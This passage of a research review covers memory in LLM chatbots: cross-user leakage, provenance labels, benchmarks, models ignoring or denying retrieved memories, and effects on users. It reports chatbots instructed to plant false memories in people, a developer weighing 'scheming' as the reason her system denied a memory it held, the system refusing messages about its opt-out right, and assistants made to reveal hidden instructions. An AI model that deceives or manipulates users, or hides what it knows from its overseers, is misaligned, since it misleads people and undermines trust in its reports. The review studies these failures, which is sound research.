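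Willison first assumed that ChatGPT had searched his old chats. He later concluded, from an investigation by Johann Rehberger, that it kept a detailed summary of past conversations and added this to every new chat. The summary Willison extracted listed Half Moon Bay as his home. The memory was accurate, but it came from conversations that had nothing to do with the picture. Because it was about the right person, labelling it with his name wouldn't have kept it out.

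The same summary spoiled one of his experiments. He had asked a model to work out where a photo was taken, then realised that it could have got the answer from his chats rather than from the image, so he had to run the test again.

### Memories that come from outsiders

A chatbot can also store text supplied by outsiders and later present it as its own recollection. *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's* (Atkins, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with an early chatbot that had long-term memory. *AgentCanary* (2026) found that many agents still appear to trust whatever they retrieve from memory without rechecking it. A source label helps only if the software sets it from the text's real origin, such as the account that sent it, and doesn't copy it from the text.

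### Tests with groups and fictional characters

Many memory tests have only one user, so they can't measure how well a system tells people apart. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write workplace group chats and tied every question to a particular person. The right answer can depend on who is asking. For example, "token" means a piece of text to someone working on language models but a credential to a colleague designing a login system.

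The best memory system answered 46.0% of the questions correctly. Keyword search over the original messages scored 43.2% and beat the other four agent memory systems, including Mem0 at 25.7%. On questions about decisions that had changed, no system scored above 27.1%.

Yang and colleagues conclude that memory systems lose the structure of the conversation and the identity of the speakers when they write memories. The systems use a person's ID to keep memory stores separate, but not to interpret messages. Keyword search has the advantage of leaving the messages as people wrote them. The low scores are harder to interpret because the researchers kept only questions that a retrieval-based baseline had failed to answer.

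SpeakerMem-R1 keeps the original messages with the speakers' names and adds a second set of records with sources and owners. Zheng and colleagues ran it on GroupMemBench and two other group-chat tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then with GPT-5.6-luna.

| System | GroupMemBench | SocialMemBench | EverMemBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeakerMem-R1 | 47.9 / 42.7 | 69.2 / 64.4 | 61.9 / 60.0 |
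| Keyword search | 44.6 / 46.2 | 28.6 / 30.0 | 52.5 / 56.3 |
| HippoRAG, a graph-based search | 27.0 / 27.1 | 55.9 / 61.3 | 48.0 / 57.6 |
| Mem0 | 21.6 / 20.3 | 13.7 / 14.0 | 19.9 / 24.4 |

SpeakerMem-R1 led on all three tests with DeepSeek, but keyword search beat it on GroupMemBench with GPT. Its 69.2% on SocialMemBench came from a version without one of the search steps; the full version scored 64.9%. Putting the entire conversation in the prompt worked at least as well on that test, at 69.4% and 71.3%. SpeakerMem-R1 differs from the other systems in more than its labels, so we can't tell from the table how much the labels contributed.

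#### Facts a character shouldn't know

Fiction provides a better test of labels, because a character may state something true that only other characters know. *Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Inspector Lestrade confirming a deduction that Holmes made when Lestrade wasn't there. The model could have drawn the fact from a memory store shared by all the characters or from its training data.

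The ReverieMem paper includes 4,386 multiple-choice questions about eight novels. Some are about facts a character could know at a given point in the story. The rest are about facts the character couldn't know, and the right choice is to decline to answer. The ReverieMem system gives each character separate first-person memories and labels every shared fact with the characters who know it.

| Set-up | Correct answers about known facts | Correct refusals about unknown facts |
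|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 36.4% | 38.2% |
| Ordinary RAG | 63.8% | 10.0% |
| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% |
| ReverieMem ignoring the labels | 55.0% | 49.8% |
| ReverieMem with random labels | 30.5% | 77.2% |

Characters were much worse at refusing with ordinary RAG than with no retrieval, presumably because RAG retrieved answers they shouldn't have had. With random labels, the characters still refused often, but they also lost access to many facts they should have known.

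The comparison shows how much correct labels can help, but it does not test how well software would assign them. Tang and colleagues checked the labels by hand against the novels, and the test's correct answers depend on the same judgements about who knows what. A system that labelled memories without human checks would probably score lower.

### Separate stores, filters and labels

Memories that should never mix are safest stored separately. Some companion apps separate facts about the user from facts about the character. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes one, Miru, that keeps human records and persona records. In August 2025, OpenAI added project-only memory to ChatGPT, which Willison had asked for. This would also suit an author working on two books.

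*Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) measured how often a memory store shared by 99 simulated users put another person's account record in the prompt. In the main set-up, this happened for 84.7% of the apps that a task required. Across 54 combinations of search method, query and note format, the rate never fell below 28.9%. Only splitting the store by user reduced it to zero.

Systems designed to keep memories separate do not always do so. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a live service whose searches were supposed to stay within one group of agents. About 44% of searches from outside the group returned the group's record. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) describes another product that failed to keep users' memories separate. According to a later bug report, its search function had left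 out a filter.

Separate stores are also a poor fit for families and teams, whose members talk about each other. The alternative is one store with a filter. Deng and Sinchaisri tried a strict one that kept only facts about the person in the current conversation. On their main test, it reduced the share of prompts containing a fact about the wrong person from 12.1% to zero. But when a user asked about someone who wasn't in the conversation, the filter let through only 2% of the facts needed.

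A softer filter worked better for such questions. When a name could refer to several people, the software gave each candidate a score:

score = in the conversation (1 or 0) + link to those present + 0.25 × recency

It then turned the scores into probabilities:

P(candidate) = exp(score / 0.5) / sum of exp(score / 0.5) over all candidates

Suppose a user is chatting with Maya and asks about Alex. Alex Chen accounts for 0.6 of Maya's links to other people and has a recency of 0.4, so his score is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. Alex Ortiz accounts for 0.1 of her links and has a recency of 0.8, so his score is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The formula gives Chen a probability of 69%, and the software drops the facts about Ortiz.

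This filter left a fact about the wrong person in 3.2% of prompts and kept 98.5% of the facts about absent people. It can't help when the store records two people only as "John", as in LoCoMo. Even the strict filter let in facts from a namesake's conversation for 30% of those questions. A unique ID for each person would separate the two Johns, as long as the software assigned it when saving the memory.

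#### When the model reads the label

Labels in the prompt also help protect against these errors. In a deliberately difficult test, So and colleagues replaced the user's own record for one app with someone else's. Seven models acted on the wrong person's record in 92 of 305 runs when the note didn't name its owner, and once when the note named its owner in the sentence.

Wording made a large difference. In a different note format, a tag with the owner's name at the end of the line reduced errors from 28 of 35 runs to 0 for Grok 4.7, but only from 31 to 28 for Claude Sonnet 5. Putting the name at the start of the line reduced Sonnet's errors to 3. A general instruction to use only the user's own records was much less effective than naming the owner. For Bettina, this favours saving "Priya is allergic to hazelnuts" over "Allergic to hazelnuts [user: Priya]".

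Wrong labels are dangerous because models rely on them. Most of the errors came back when So and colleagues labelled the other person's record as the user's. The software should therefore identify a record's owner from the logged-in account rather than have a model guess it from the text.

Labels that describe how reliable a memory is seem to work less well than labels that name its owner. Kwon gave five models a false memory that a colleague was an administrator and had them decide whether to approve requests from that colleague. Adding "a user states" made little difference on four of the five, although "probably" greatly reduced approvals. In another version, an "unverified" tag had no effect on two models. A model can tell from the owner's name whether Priya has the allergy, but when a memory is tagged "unverified" it still has to decide what to do about the doubt.

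Links to evidence make such a decision easier to check. In *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) store the original words separately from the claims a model derives from them, and require every claim to link to a supporting passage. Their system scored 48.3% on BEAM-100K, a test of long conversations, compared with 40.7% for the next best system. It did worse than some rivals on LoCoMo questions that combine several facts. Neither test measures errors about sources separately.

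GAIA, another system described in *A Life of Its Own*, uses a simpler rule that counts the user's statements as evidence and excludes the assistant's. But this rule can't detect when the software has filed a user's statement about someone else under the wrong name.

Kwon found that a second source worked better than a warning for consequential decisions. All three models he tested decided correctly every time when they could check the false memory against a reliable staff directory. The assistant can use Priya as its second source by asking her about the allergy before it recommends a cake.

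## How models treat a memory once it is in the prompt

Suppose the software retrieves Priya's hazelnut allergy and puts it in Bettina's prompt with the right name. The model can still get the answer wrong, and comparing the prompt with the answer shows how:

| What the prompt contains | What Bettina answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Priya is allergic to hazelnuts | "You can't eat hazelnuts." | Use |
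| Priya is allergic to hazelnuts | "Try the hazelnut praline cake." | Failure to use |
| Priya is allergic to hazelnuts | "You're allergic to walnuts, not hazelnuts." | Contradiction |
| Priya is allergic to hazelnuts | "You've never told me about an allergy." | Denial |
| Priya is allergic to milk (false) | "You can't drink milk." | Acceptance of a false memory |

The last answer is faithful but inaccurate. If the allergy were missing from the prompt, the praline recommendation would be a retrieval failure, but Priya would read the same words either way.

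### How often retrieved memories go unused

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, tested all nine combinations of three ways of storing conversations and three ways of searching them. They used 1,540 non-adversarial questions from LoCoMo, the set of scripted long conversations. GPT-5-mini answered each question once with the top five memories in its prompt and once with none.

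A language model then judged whether each retrieved memory was relevant and whether the memories had improved the answer. It also sorted the wrong answers into three groups:

- **Retrieval failure:** the prompt lacked the information needed.
- **Use failure:** the prompt contained at least one relevant memory, but the answer was still wrong.
- **Contradiction:** the answer conflicted with the retrieved memories. Yuan and colleagues call this "hallucination".

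The table shows each outcome as a percentage of all questions. "Combined" means a model picked the best five results from both kinds of search.

| Stored text | Search | Correct | Retrieval failure | Use failure | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | Embedding | 77.9 | 15.8 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Original messages | Keyword | 59.2 | 35.3 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| Original messages | Combined | 81.1 | 11.4 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
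| Extracted facts | Embedding | 72.2 | 21.2 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| Extracted facts | Keyword | 49.4 | 46.3 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Extracted facts | Combined | 77.3 | 15.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Session summaries | Embedding | 70.1 | 20.4 | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| Session summaries | Keyword | 62.7 | 29.8 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| Session summaries | Combined | 73.3 | 18.2 | 7.1 | 1.4 |

Retrieval failures were the largest group in every row. *EvalMem* (2026) reports the same ranking for seven memory systems on three datasets. But as search improves, the model causes a larger share of the remaining errors. In the worst system, 9% of the errors were use failures and contradictions, compared with 39% in the best. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) also found that unused memories accounted for more of the failures in stronger systems, although missed retrieval was still the most common cause.

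Yuan and colleagues count an error as a retrieval failure even if the fact was never stored, so some of these errors happened when the software saved the conversation. They count an error as a use failure if the prompt contained at least one relevant memory, even if the question needed two. Behnam and Wang's results on LongMemEval suggest that the difference matters, since answers improved sharply only when the prompt contained all the needed memories.

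The judge also mislabelled some failures. People labelled 200 of the wrong answers and found 39 use failures, 16 of which the judge had called retrieval failures. The judge made the opposite mistake seven times. Its total of 31 use failures was about a fifth too low, which isn't nearly enough to change the ranking.

### Recalling a fact without acting on it

LoCoMo questions are direct requests for a fact, so their wording shows what to look for. Priya is more likely to ask for a cake recipe and expect Bettina to remember the allergy. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested both situations with 1,000 preferences and personal facts from 50 invented users. For example, one question might be whether the user has any seasonal allergies. In a separate session, the user asks for a picnic location and packing list, and the response should take the pollen allergy into account.

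Four of the 16 systems had no memory store and received the whole history, about 30,000 tokens on average. If such a model recalls an allergy in one session but ignores it in another, retrieval can't be the cause. GPT-4o mini acted on only 16.3% of the facts it could recall, while the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted on about two-thirds. The average rate across the systems was lowest for facts about health.

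GPT-4o mini did much better with Mem0, which gave it a few extracted facts instead of the full history. It then acted on 54.6% of what it could recall. To find out what went wrong in the rest, Feng and colleagues took the 722 cases in which Mem0 passed the recall test but failed the paired task, and put the right information directly into the prompt:

| What fixed the response | Diagnosis | Share of cases |
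|---|---|---|
| Adding the original conversation | Retrieval | 30.7% |
| Adding the fact in plain words, after the conversation had failed | Comprehension | 53.0% |
| Neither | Application | 16.2% |

These results seem to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' finding that retrieval is the main problem. However, Feng and colleagues chose cases in which a direct question had already brought up the fact, which excludes memories the search could never find. They also used an older model and hid many of the facts in requests such as editing an email. When the user had stated the fact outright, retrieval was the largest category, at 48.7%.

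The experiment shows which repair works, but not what the original prompt contained. Mem0 may already have supplied the allergy in plain words, and the model may have missed it among the other memories. Some of the failures may be harmless. A judge compared each response with one written without any memory, so a picnic plan that would suit anyone could fail because it wasn't visibly better than the plan written without memory.

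### The chatbot that denied having a memory

In August 2026, a developer found her system denying a memory that was in its prompt. The system had been running since November 2025, retrieving memories for every call and saving the full prompt. On 16 August, she told it that she had finished a technical AI safety course. On the evening of 22 August, she mentioned the course again and added that she didn't know if it knew. The system replied that it hadn't known, that it had no memory of conversations before the current session, and that it was learning everything she told it now.

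The saved prompt contained her sentence from 16 August, in a block of earlier messages labelled with the speaker and channel. The sentence had also been in the prompts for two other calls in the previous fifteen minutes.

The system was wrong to say that the news was new, because the prompt contained her earlier sentence, retrieved from the store. The reply was partly right in that the model itself keeps nothing between calls.

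The developer searched 88 calls with retrieved memories for similar denials. Her search pattern found two, but one was a false alarm when she read it. One in 88 is 1.1%, which is a lower bound for those calls because the pattern may have missed denials worded differently. It is also a poor estimate of how often the system makes such denials in general. With a single case, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 6%, and the system may have had no reason to mention its memory in many of the calls.

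The figure falls within the 0.4% to 1.4% range that Yuan and colleagues report for contradictions, but the two rates measure different errors. Their judge looked for answers that conflict with a memory's content, such as giving April instead of March. A denial is a false claim that the memories don't exist, and the developer found no study that had measured how often this happens.

#### Four explanations

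The developer considered four explanations and couldn't choose between them. She had saved the prompt, so the call can be repeated with one thing changed at a time. She proposed the first two tests in the table, and the other two extend the same idea.

| Explanation | Change to the saved prompt | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: the model overlooked memories at the end of a long prompt | Move the memories, keeping their label | Denials depend on position |
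| Classification: the model doesn't treat retrieved text as its own remembering | Rename the block, keeping its position | Denials depend on the label |
| Stock phrase: the model produced a familiar sentence about having no memory | Remove "I don't know if you knew that" | Denials become rarer |
| Scheming: the system had a reason to hide what it knew | Replace the day's disputes with neutral text of the same length | Denials become rarer |

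The first step would be to run the unchanged prompt many times. If the denial almost never recurred, small differences between versions would mean little. The effects of position and label are hard to separate completely, since memories placed next to the user's message may look like part of it. The developer said she had no design that avoided this problem.

The other evidence doesn't settle the matter. Twenty hours after the denial, during a scheduled run with no user present, the system brought up its retrieved memories and said it had discussed them with her before, so it could recognise such text as memory, at least in that prompt. The denial could plausibly have been a stock phrase, because models often begin by saying what they lack. The answering prompt in *SAFE-Mem* (2026), another memory system, includes the instruction "Do not open with what you lack."

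The developer called scheming the most interesting explanation and the least supported. Earlier that evening, the system had received drafts of test messages by mistake, saying that she was suspending its right to opt out, and it had refused all three times. This dispute might have given it a motive to be uncooperative, but it is hard to see what it would gain by hiding that it knew about a course. Even if removing the dispute stopped the denials, this would show only that the earlier messages affected the answer, not that the system intended to deceive.

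### Accepting a false memory

That morning, the system had made the opposite mistake. The developer's monitoring software had falsely logged that the system refused a request, and the system adopted the entry as its own memory and added details to it. The developer corrected the record that afternoon.

Models usually accept a false memory if nothing in the prompt contradicts it. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested four groups of models that had no source except a shared memory store. They declined to answer in all 1,551 trials in which the store supplied nothing, but when it supplied one false memory and no true one, they repeated the false memory as fact in 97% to 99% of trials.

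A model in that position cannot detect the error, so the result is better evidence of the danger of saving false memories than of the quality of the model's judgement. The models did considerably better when the prompt held a true memory alongside the false one, giving only the false version in 15% of 160 trials and both versions in another 29%. But when there were three or more false memories and one true one, they gave only the false version 42% of the time.

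Telling a model to distrust its memory is a crude remedy. In Kwon's test with the supposed administrator, the instruction stopped the wrong approvals, but the models then passed every request to a human, even when the memory was correct.

A memory of this kind can be true at first and become false later. Kwon also wrote conversations in which the colleague really had been an administrator and later lost the role without anyone mentioning it in the chat. Mem0 and LangMem kept the old role as a plain fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then approved every request that went beyond the colleague's real permissions.

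#### Planted records in a small open model

After the denial, the developer tested how a record competes with the rules in the same prompt. She used Qwen3-8B, a small open model whose internal activity she could inspect. In an exploratory study, a planted record pushed the model towards the answer it supported in 273 of 300 items. The model's answer changed only when this push was stronger than its initial leaning the other way.

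She also wanted to know whether the model internally represents a conflict between a record and the rules. The first study couldn't show this because the records in the two conditions were worded differently. A simple classifier could tell the conditions apart perfectly from the records' text alone, so a difference inside the model might have reflected only the wording.

She registered her predictions and analysis for the second study in advance. She kept the record the same and changed the rule next to it, so that the two agreed in one condition and conflicted in the other. The record again shifted the model's answers. A *probe*, a classifier trained on the model's internal activity, distinguished agreement from conflict with 85.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

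In one control, the developer kept the question and the record the same but changed a rule unrelated to the question. A probe that detected only the relevant conflict would have scored at chance, but this one scored 61.5%, with an interval from 53.1% to 69.8%. The study provides evidence that Qwen3-8B's internal activity differs when a record conflicts with a rule, but some of what the probe detected was not specific to the relevant rule.

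The probe scored at least 91.7% on six of the eight rules and only 58.3% on the other two. Those were also the two rules on which the record couldn't change the model's behaviour. The developer noticed this pattern afterwards and plans to test it separately. None of these experiments reproduced the denial, so they can't show which of her four explanations is right.

### Finding the cause in the prompt log

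Without her log, the developer would have had only the reply, which would have looked like an accurate report that the search had found nothing. She might have spent days trying to improve the search even though it had worked.

*HoMe* (2026) applies the same method to whole test runs, with a diagnostic step that compares what the store contained, what the search returned and what reached the model. In one failed case, a user had said both that they had started a book by Daniel Dennett and that they had never read any of his books. The search returned the first statement but not the second, so the model could not detect the contradiction. Better search could fix that error, but not the one in another case, where the prompt contained two conflicting statements and the model answered "Yes."

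An investigator can trace a missing fact in the same order:

1. If it isn't in the store, the software failed to save it or later deleted it.
2. If it is in the store but not in the prompt, retrieval failed.
3. If it is in the prompt but the answer ignores, contradicts or denies it, the model failed to use it.

The log therefore has to include the complete prompt the model received, including the instructions, the memories and their order. A list of search results isn't enough, because the software may have shortened or dropped some of them before the call. The investigator also needs a copy of the store from that time, since a later update could have added or removed the fact. To repeat the call, they also need the model version and settings.

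Such logs contain private information. The developer published only the sentence about her course because the same block held other personal material. Users of commercial assistants usually can't see the full prompt. According to *PersistBench* (2026), outsiders have learned about how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini insert memories by getting the assistants to reveal their hidden instructions. A user can report a denial in one of these products but can't tell whether the memory was in the prompt.

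Anyone who searches their logs for denials should also report how many calls they checked. If they find none in 300 comparable calls, and their search would have caught any denial, the true rate is probably below 1%. Finding none in ten calls is compatible with a rate of about 25%.

#### Why asking the model doesn't help

A chatbot's explanation of why it forgot something may be wrong. Asking for one starts a new call, and the model writes its answer from whatever that prompt contains, which may no longer include the original memories. The developer's system had already said it didn't know about the course because it had no memory of earlier conversations, and the saved prompt showed that this was wrong.

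Research on whether models can observe their own internal states gives little reason to trust such explanations. In one kind of experiment, researchers insert a concept into a model's internal activity and ask the model whether it notices anything. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports that the model never met the strict standard for success. It also describes other work in which models detected something unusual but couldn't identify it.

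*MemoSync* (2026), a tool for programmers who work with coding agents, labels the agent's own citations of memories "self-reported" and the findings of a separate audit "audit-found". After each task, the audit compares the full exchange with the memories in the prompt and records whether the agent violated each memory, changed its work because of it, or showed no visible effect. The audit can catch a violated memory that the agent never mentioned. It still relies on a model's judgement, but a programmer can check its findings against the exchange.

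## Effects on the people who talk to these systems

Developers usually invent a past for a chatbot because they expect users to benefit from talking to it. Of these chatbots, Future You has been tested in the most experiments. It is meant to strengthen *future self-continuity*, which is how connected people feel to the person they will be decades from now. Earlier research links this feeling to saving more money and doing better in school.

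### The first Future You trial

In the 2024 trial, Pataranutaporn and colleagues randomly assigned people aged 18 to 30 to four groups and analysed results from 344 of them. One group filled in the life questionnaire and chatted with their simulated future selves for 10 to 30 minutes. Another chatted with a generic assistant, a third filled in the questionnaire without chatting, and a fourth did neither.

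Before and after, everyone rated their anxiety on a seven-point scale. They also answered questions about how similar they felt to their 60-year-old selves and how vividly and positively they saw themselves in ten years. The answers to these questions make up the continuity score.

| Group | People | Average change in anxiety | Average change in continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated future self | 73 | −0.68 | +0.42 |
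| Generic chatbot | 103 | −0.12 | +0.06 |
| Questionnaire only | 76 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| Neither | 92 | +0.21 | 0.00 |

Cohen's d measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The effect of Future You on continuity, calculated from the published averages and spreads, was 0.79 compared with doing neither, 0.65 compared with the generic chatbot and 0.30 compared with the questionnaire. For anxiety, the figures were 0.68, 0.37 and 0.39, in the same order.

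The continuity result is stronger than the anxiety result, because the difference in anxiety between people who talked to the simulated self and those who talked to the generic chatbot narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). Feelings of being overwhelmed fell by the same amount in both groups, so some of the emotional relief may come from chatting with any friendly chatbot. The simulated self had no significant effect on optimism, self-esteem or concern for future consequences.

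There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The two groups that filled in the long questionnaire were the smallest. If the groups started out equal, more people dropped out of these two or failed the checks, and those who remained may have been unusually willing to reflect on their lives. The published statistics for anxiety also imply a sample of 380, not 344. The researchers measured everything immediately after the session, so the trial can't show how long the effects last.

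### Text, voice or a moving face

In the 2025 trial, Albrecht and colleagues divided 92 people into four groups of 23. Three groups talked to a simulated future self for about seven minutes, one by text, one through a clone of their own voice, and one with an animated avatar of their aged face. The control group talked to a generic chatbot with a neutral voice.

After adjustment for starting scores, continuity was higher than in the control group by 0.60 points with text, 0.74 with the avatar and 0.76 with voice. The three formats did not differ significantly, though the researchers acknowledge that they could have missed subtle differences with such small groups. The earlier effect on anxiety didn't reappear. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the groups differed from the control group on any emotional measure.

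Users' impressions of the conversation predicted the gains better than its format did. Gains in continuity correlated with how persuasive (0.39) and how realistic (0.35) users found the chatbot. The stronger correlation accounts for about 15% of the variation. Users gave these ratings after the chat, so feeling closer to their future selves may have led them to rate the chatbot more generously. If the correlations include the control group, which found its chatbot less realistic and gained little, that would also have raised them.

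#### What the trials leave out

Neither trial measures the effect of the invented memories alone. In both, the simulated self came with a personal questionnaire, an aged portrait and a backstory, and the generic chatbot had none of these. The 2024 trial separates out the effect of the questionnaire, but not those of the portrait, the role-play and the memories. Albrecht and colleagues say their generic chatbot may not have been an ideal control. A better test would compare two versions of the same future self, one with the generated memories and one with only the user's survey answers.

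A third trial comes closer because it varied the life the simulated self had led. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people aged 18 to 28 to name a decision they faced, such as whether to apply to law school or medical school. Some then talked to an older self who had "lived" one of the options. Others talked to two selves, one for each option, or to three, the third of whom had taken a path the system suggested.

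People who met only one future self shifted towards its choice more often than the control group did. Those who met two shifted in both directions, and those who met three were more likely than the control group to choose the path the system had suggested.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues see this last result as evidence that simulations can widen people's choices. The result also means a developer can influence a major decision by choosing which future selves the user meets. But each self argued for its own option, so the effect could come from the argument rather than the memories. The trial also recorded only what people said they would choose.

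### An invented death

In the 2024 trial, anxiety fell by an average of 0.68 points after the chat with the future self, but the standard deviation was 1.52, so some users may have become more anxious.

In Popular Science's *I spoke to a 60-year-old AI version of myself*, reporter Mack DeGeurin asked a simulated older self about its biggest regrets. It replied that it had neglected its mother to finish a first book, and that she "passed away unexpectedly" before the book came out.

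The death may already have been in the backstory, or the model may have made it up because answering the question required a regret. Either way, the message describes the death of a real person in the voice of her child. DeGeurin found the conversation unsettling but mostly generic. Someone whose mother was seriously ill might have reacted very differently.

An accuracy check can't catch such a message, and a faithfulness check would pass it if the death was in the backstory. To prevent such messages, a developer needs a separate rule, for example that the model may not invent deaths, illnesses or divorces for people the user has named.

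### Chatbots that planted false memories

A more lasting harm would be a change in what users themselves remember. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) with a simulated witness interview. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and divided them into four groups of 50.

The control group took the memory test without being interviewed first. The others answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. People answered in a written survey, to a chatbot with a fixed script, or to a chatbot that used GPT-4 to comment on each answer. The researchers instructed the GPT-4 chatbot to confirm the false details and sometimes elaborate on them.

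In the memory test, people rated from 1 to 7 whether they had seen each detail, and any rating above 4 for a false detail counted as a false memory. They took the same test again a week later.

| Interview | False memories, same day | False memories, a week later | Confidence in false memories, same day (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% | 0.48 |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% | 0.84 |
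| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 0.81 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 1.02 |

The percentages are shares of the five false details, not of participants. On average, people who had talked to the GPT-4 chatbot accepted 1.82 of the five. The scripted chatbot did not lead people to accept significantly more false details than the written survey did, so the conversational format alone probably doesn't explain the GPT-4 chatbot's effect. Its feedback is a more likely cause. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the GPT-4 chatbot replied that this didn't match the records. The participant later reported having seen a tattoo.

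Chan and colleagues emphasise that the GPT-4 chatbot's users still had their false memories a week later. But the control group's rate of false memories nearly doubled in that time, perhaps because the first memory test had also mentioned the false details, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4.

Every false memory gets a confidence score of at least 1, so an average below 1 means that people without any false memories counted as zeros. A group's average can therefore rise because more of its members have a false memory, even if nobody feels more confident. Confidence in true memories was about the same in all four groups.

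#### Falsehoods slipped into a discussion

In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) tested a less obvious method. They had 180 people each read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain, then divided them into five groups of 36. One group did nothing further. Another read an honest summary written by GPT-4o, and a third read a misleading one. The fourth discussed the article with an honest chatbot, and the fifth with a misleading one.

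Everyone then answered questions about whether 15 points, ten real and five false, had appeared in the article. The group with the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and the fewest correct ones, according to *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost. The group with the misleading summary had slightly more false memories than the control group, but the difference could be due to chance.

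The blog post *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?* puts the effect of the misleading chatbot at 2.92 times the control group's rate, but the post is unsigned, so this figure is less reliable than the ranking. The post also reports that the chatbot introduced one falsehood by mentioning a rumour that security grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance, then immediately asking what the user thought about balancing security and privacy. A user who answers the question has no obvious moment to challenge the rumour.

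In this experiment, people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were also less confident in their true memories than people in the honest groups. Chan and colleagues found no such difference.

People can form false memories without a conversation. In an experiment summarised by MIT Media Lab, people who saw AI-generated videos of AI-edited photos had about twice as many false memories of the original photos as people who saw the originals again. The finding could matter for simulations with a face, although the participants didn't talk to anyone.

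#### How far the results carry over

The chatbots in these experiments misled people by design about a video or an article, and none had a memory store or an invented past. The experiments show a way a chatbot could cause harm, but the 36.4% rate does not estimate how often chatbots with synthetic memories cause it.

The route also depends on whose past the chatbot describes. If a simulated mother tells her daughter about Mrs Hargreaves, the daughter doesn't gain a false memory of her own, because she was never at the library. But if the simulation invents a scene from a seaside holiday they took together, the situation is closer to the witness interview. The invented details could alter the daughter's real memories, and a chatbot that warmly agrees with whatever she adds would reinforce those details much as the GPT-4 interviewer did.

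### Forgetting which ideas came from a chatbot

People can also lose track of a chatbot's contribution when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), Zindulka, Goller and colleagues had 184 people think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, then write a sentence about each solution. The participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. They had to copy the text of the chatbot's ideas, so they knew at the time where those ideas came from.

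About a week later, the participants saw their sentences again, mixed with sentences from elsewhere. For each one they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with the chatbot, and answered the same question about the sentence.

| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With chatbot | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
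| Alone | With chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With chatbot | With chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people had written the sentence themselves, they claimed most of the chatbot's ideas as their own. They correctly attributed 37.7% of those ideas to the chatbot. Guessing would have given 50%, so the result reflects a bias and not just forgetting. One likely reason is that the test showed only the sentence, and people who recognised their own wording inferred that the idea was theirs too.

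Participants had little sense of how often they were wrong. When an idea came from the chatbot, their accuracy about its source fell by 55 percentage points, but their average confidence fell only from 85 to 80 out of 100. In these mixed cases, they were slightly more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

Zindulka and colleagues' experiment used ideas about public problems, so it doesn't directly test memories of a person's life. But its hardest condition resembles something users of these systems often do. If a chatbot invents a detail about a grandmother and her grandson retells it in his own words, he will remember telling the story himself. He might later save it in her chatbot as something he knew about her, and a source label would then attribute the invented detail to a family member.

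### Simulations of the dead

The best available evidence on simulated relatives comes from interviews. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used a chatbot to simulate someone who had died. All but four had simulated a relative. All had used the chatbot for at least a month, and most relied on general assistants such as Doubao. One woman used conversations with her simulated grandmother to work through guilt. She said she knew it wasn't real but felt as if her grandmother was forgiving her.

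Users helped shape the simulated person. One left out what she considered family shame, and others corrected replies that sounded wrong. When a simulated uncle forgot things, his nephew put it down to the uncle's age, so the failed recall made the simulation seem realistic to him. Memory errors reminded other users that they were talking to software.

Li and Lan report that users told the chatbots about their present lives, which created new memories in which the dead person seemed to take part. Over time, these memories blurred with authentic ones. The interviews are good evidence that some users experience this, but they can't show how common it is, because the researchers recruited people from social media who had kept using such chatbots. The interviews also provide no independent record for checking users' memories. A stronger study would record what relatives remember before they first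 use the chatbot and ask them again some months later.

### What disclosure can and can't do

In the 2024 trial of Future You, Pataranutaporn and colleagues told users beforehand that they would be talking to a simulation, and instructed the simulated self to mention that the future might turn out differently. One of the researchers told Popular Science that the result is "not a prophesy, but rather a possibility". Users' sense of continuity with their future selves still rose, so the benefit doesn't depend on mistaking the simulation for a real message from the future.

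DeGeurin, by contrast, found that knowing the chatbot was largely rearranging the survey answers weakened the illusion that it was real in any meaningful way. This fits the correlation between realism and gains in continuity, but one reporter's impression is weak evidence. None of the three trials compared users who received the disclosure with users who didn't, so its effect on the benefits is unknown.

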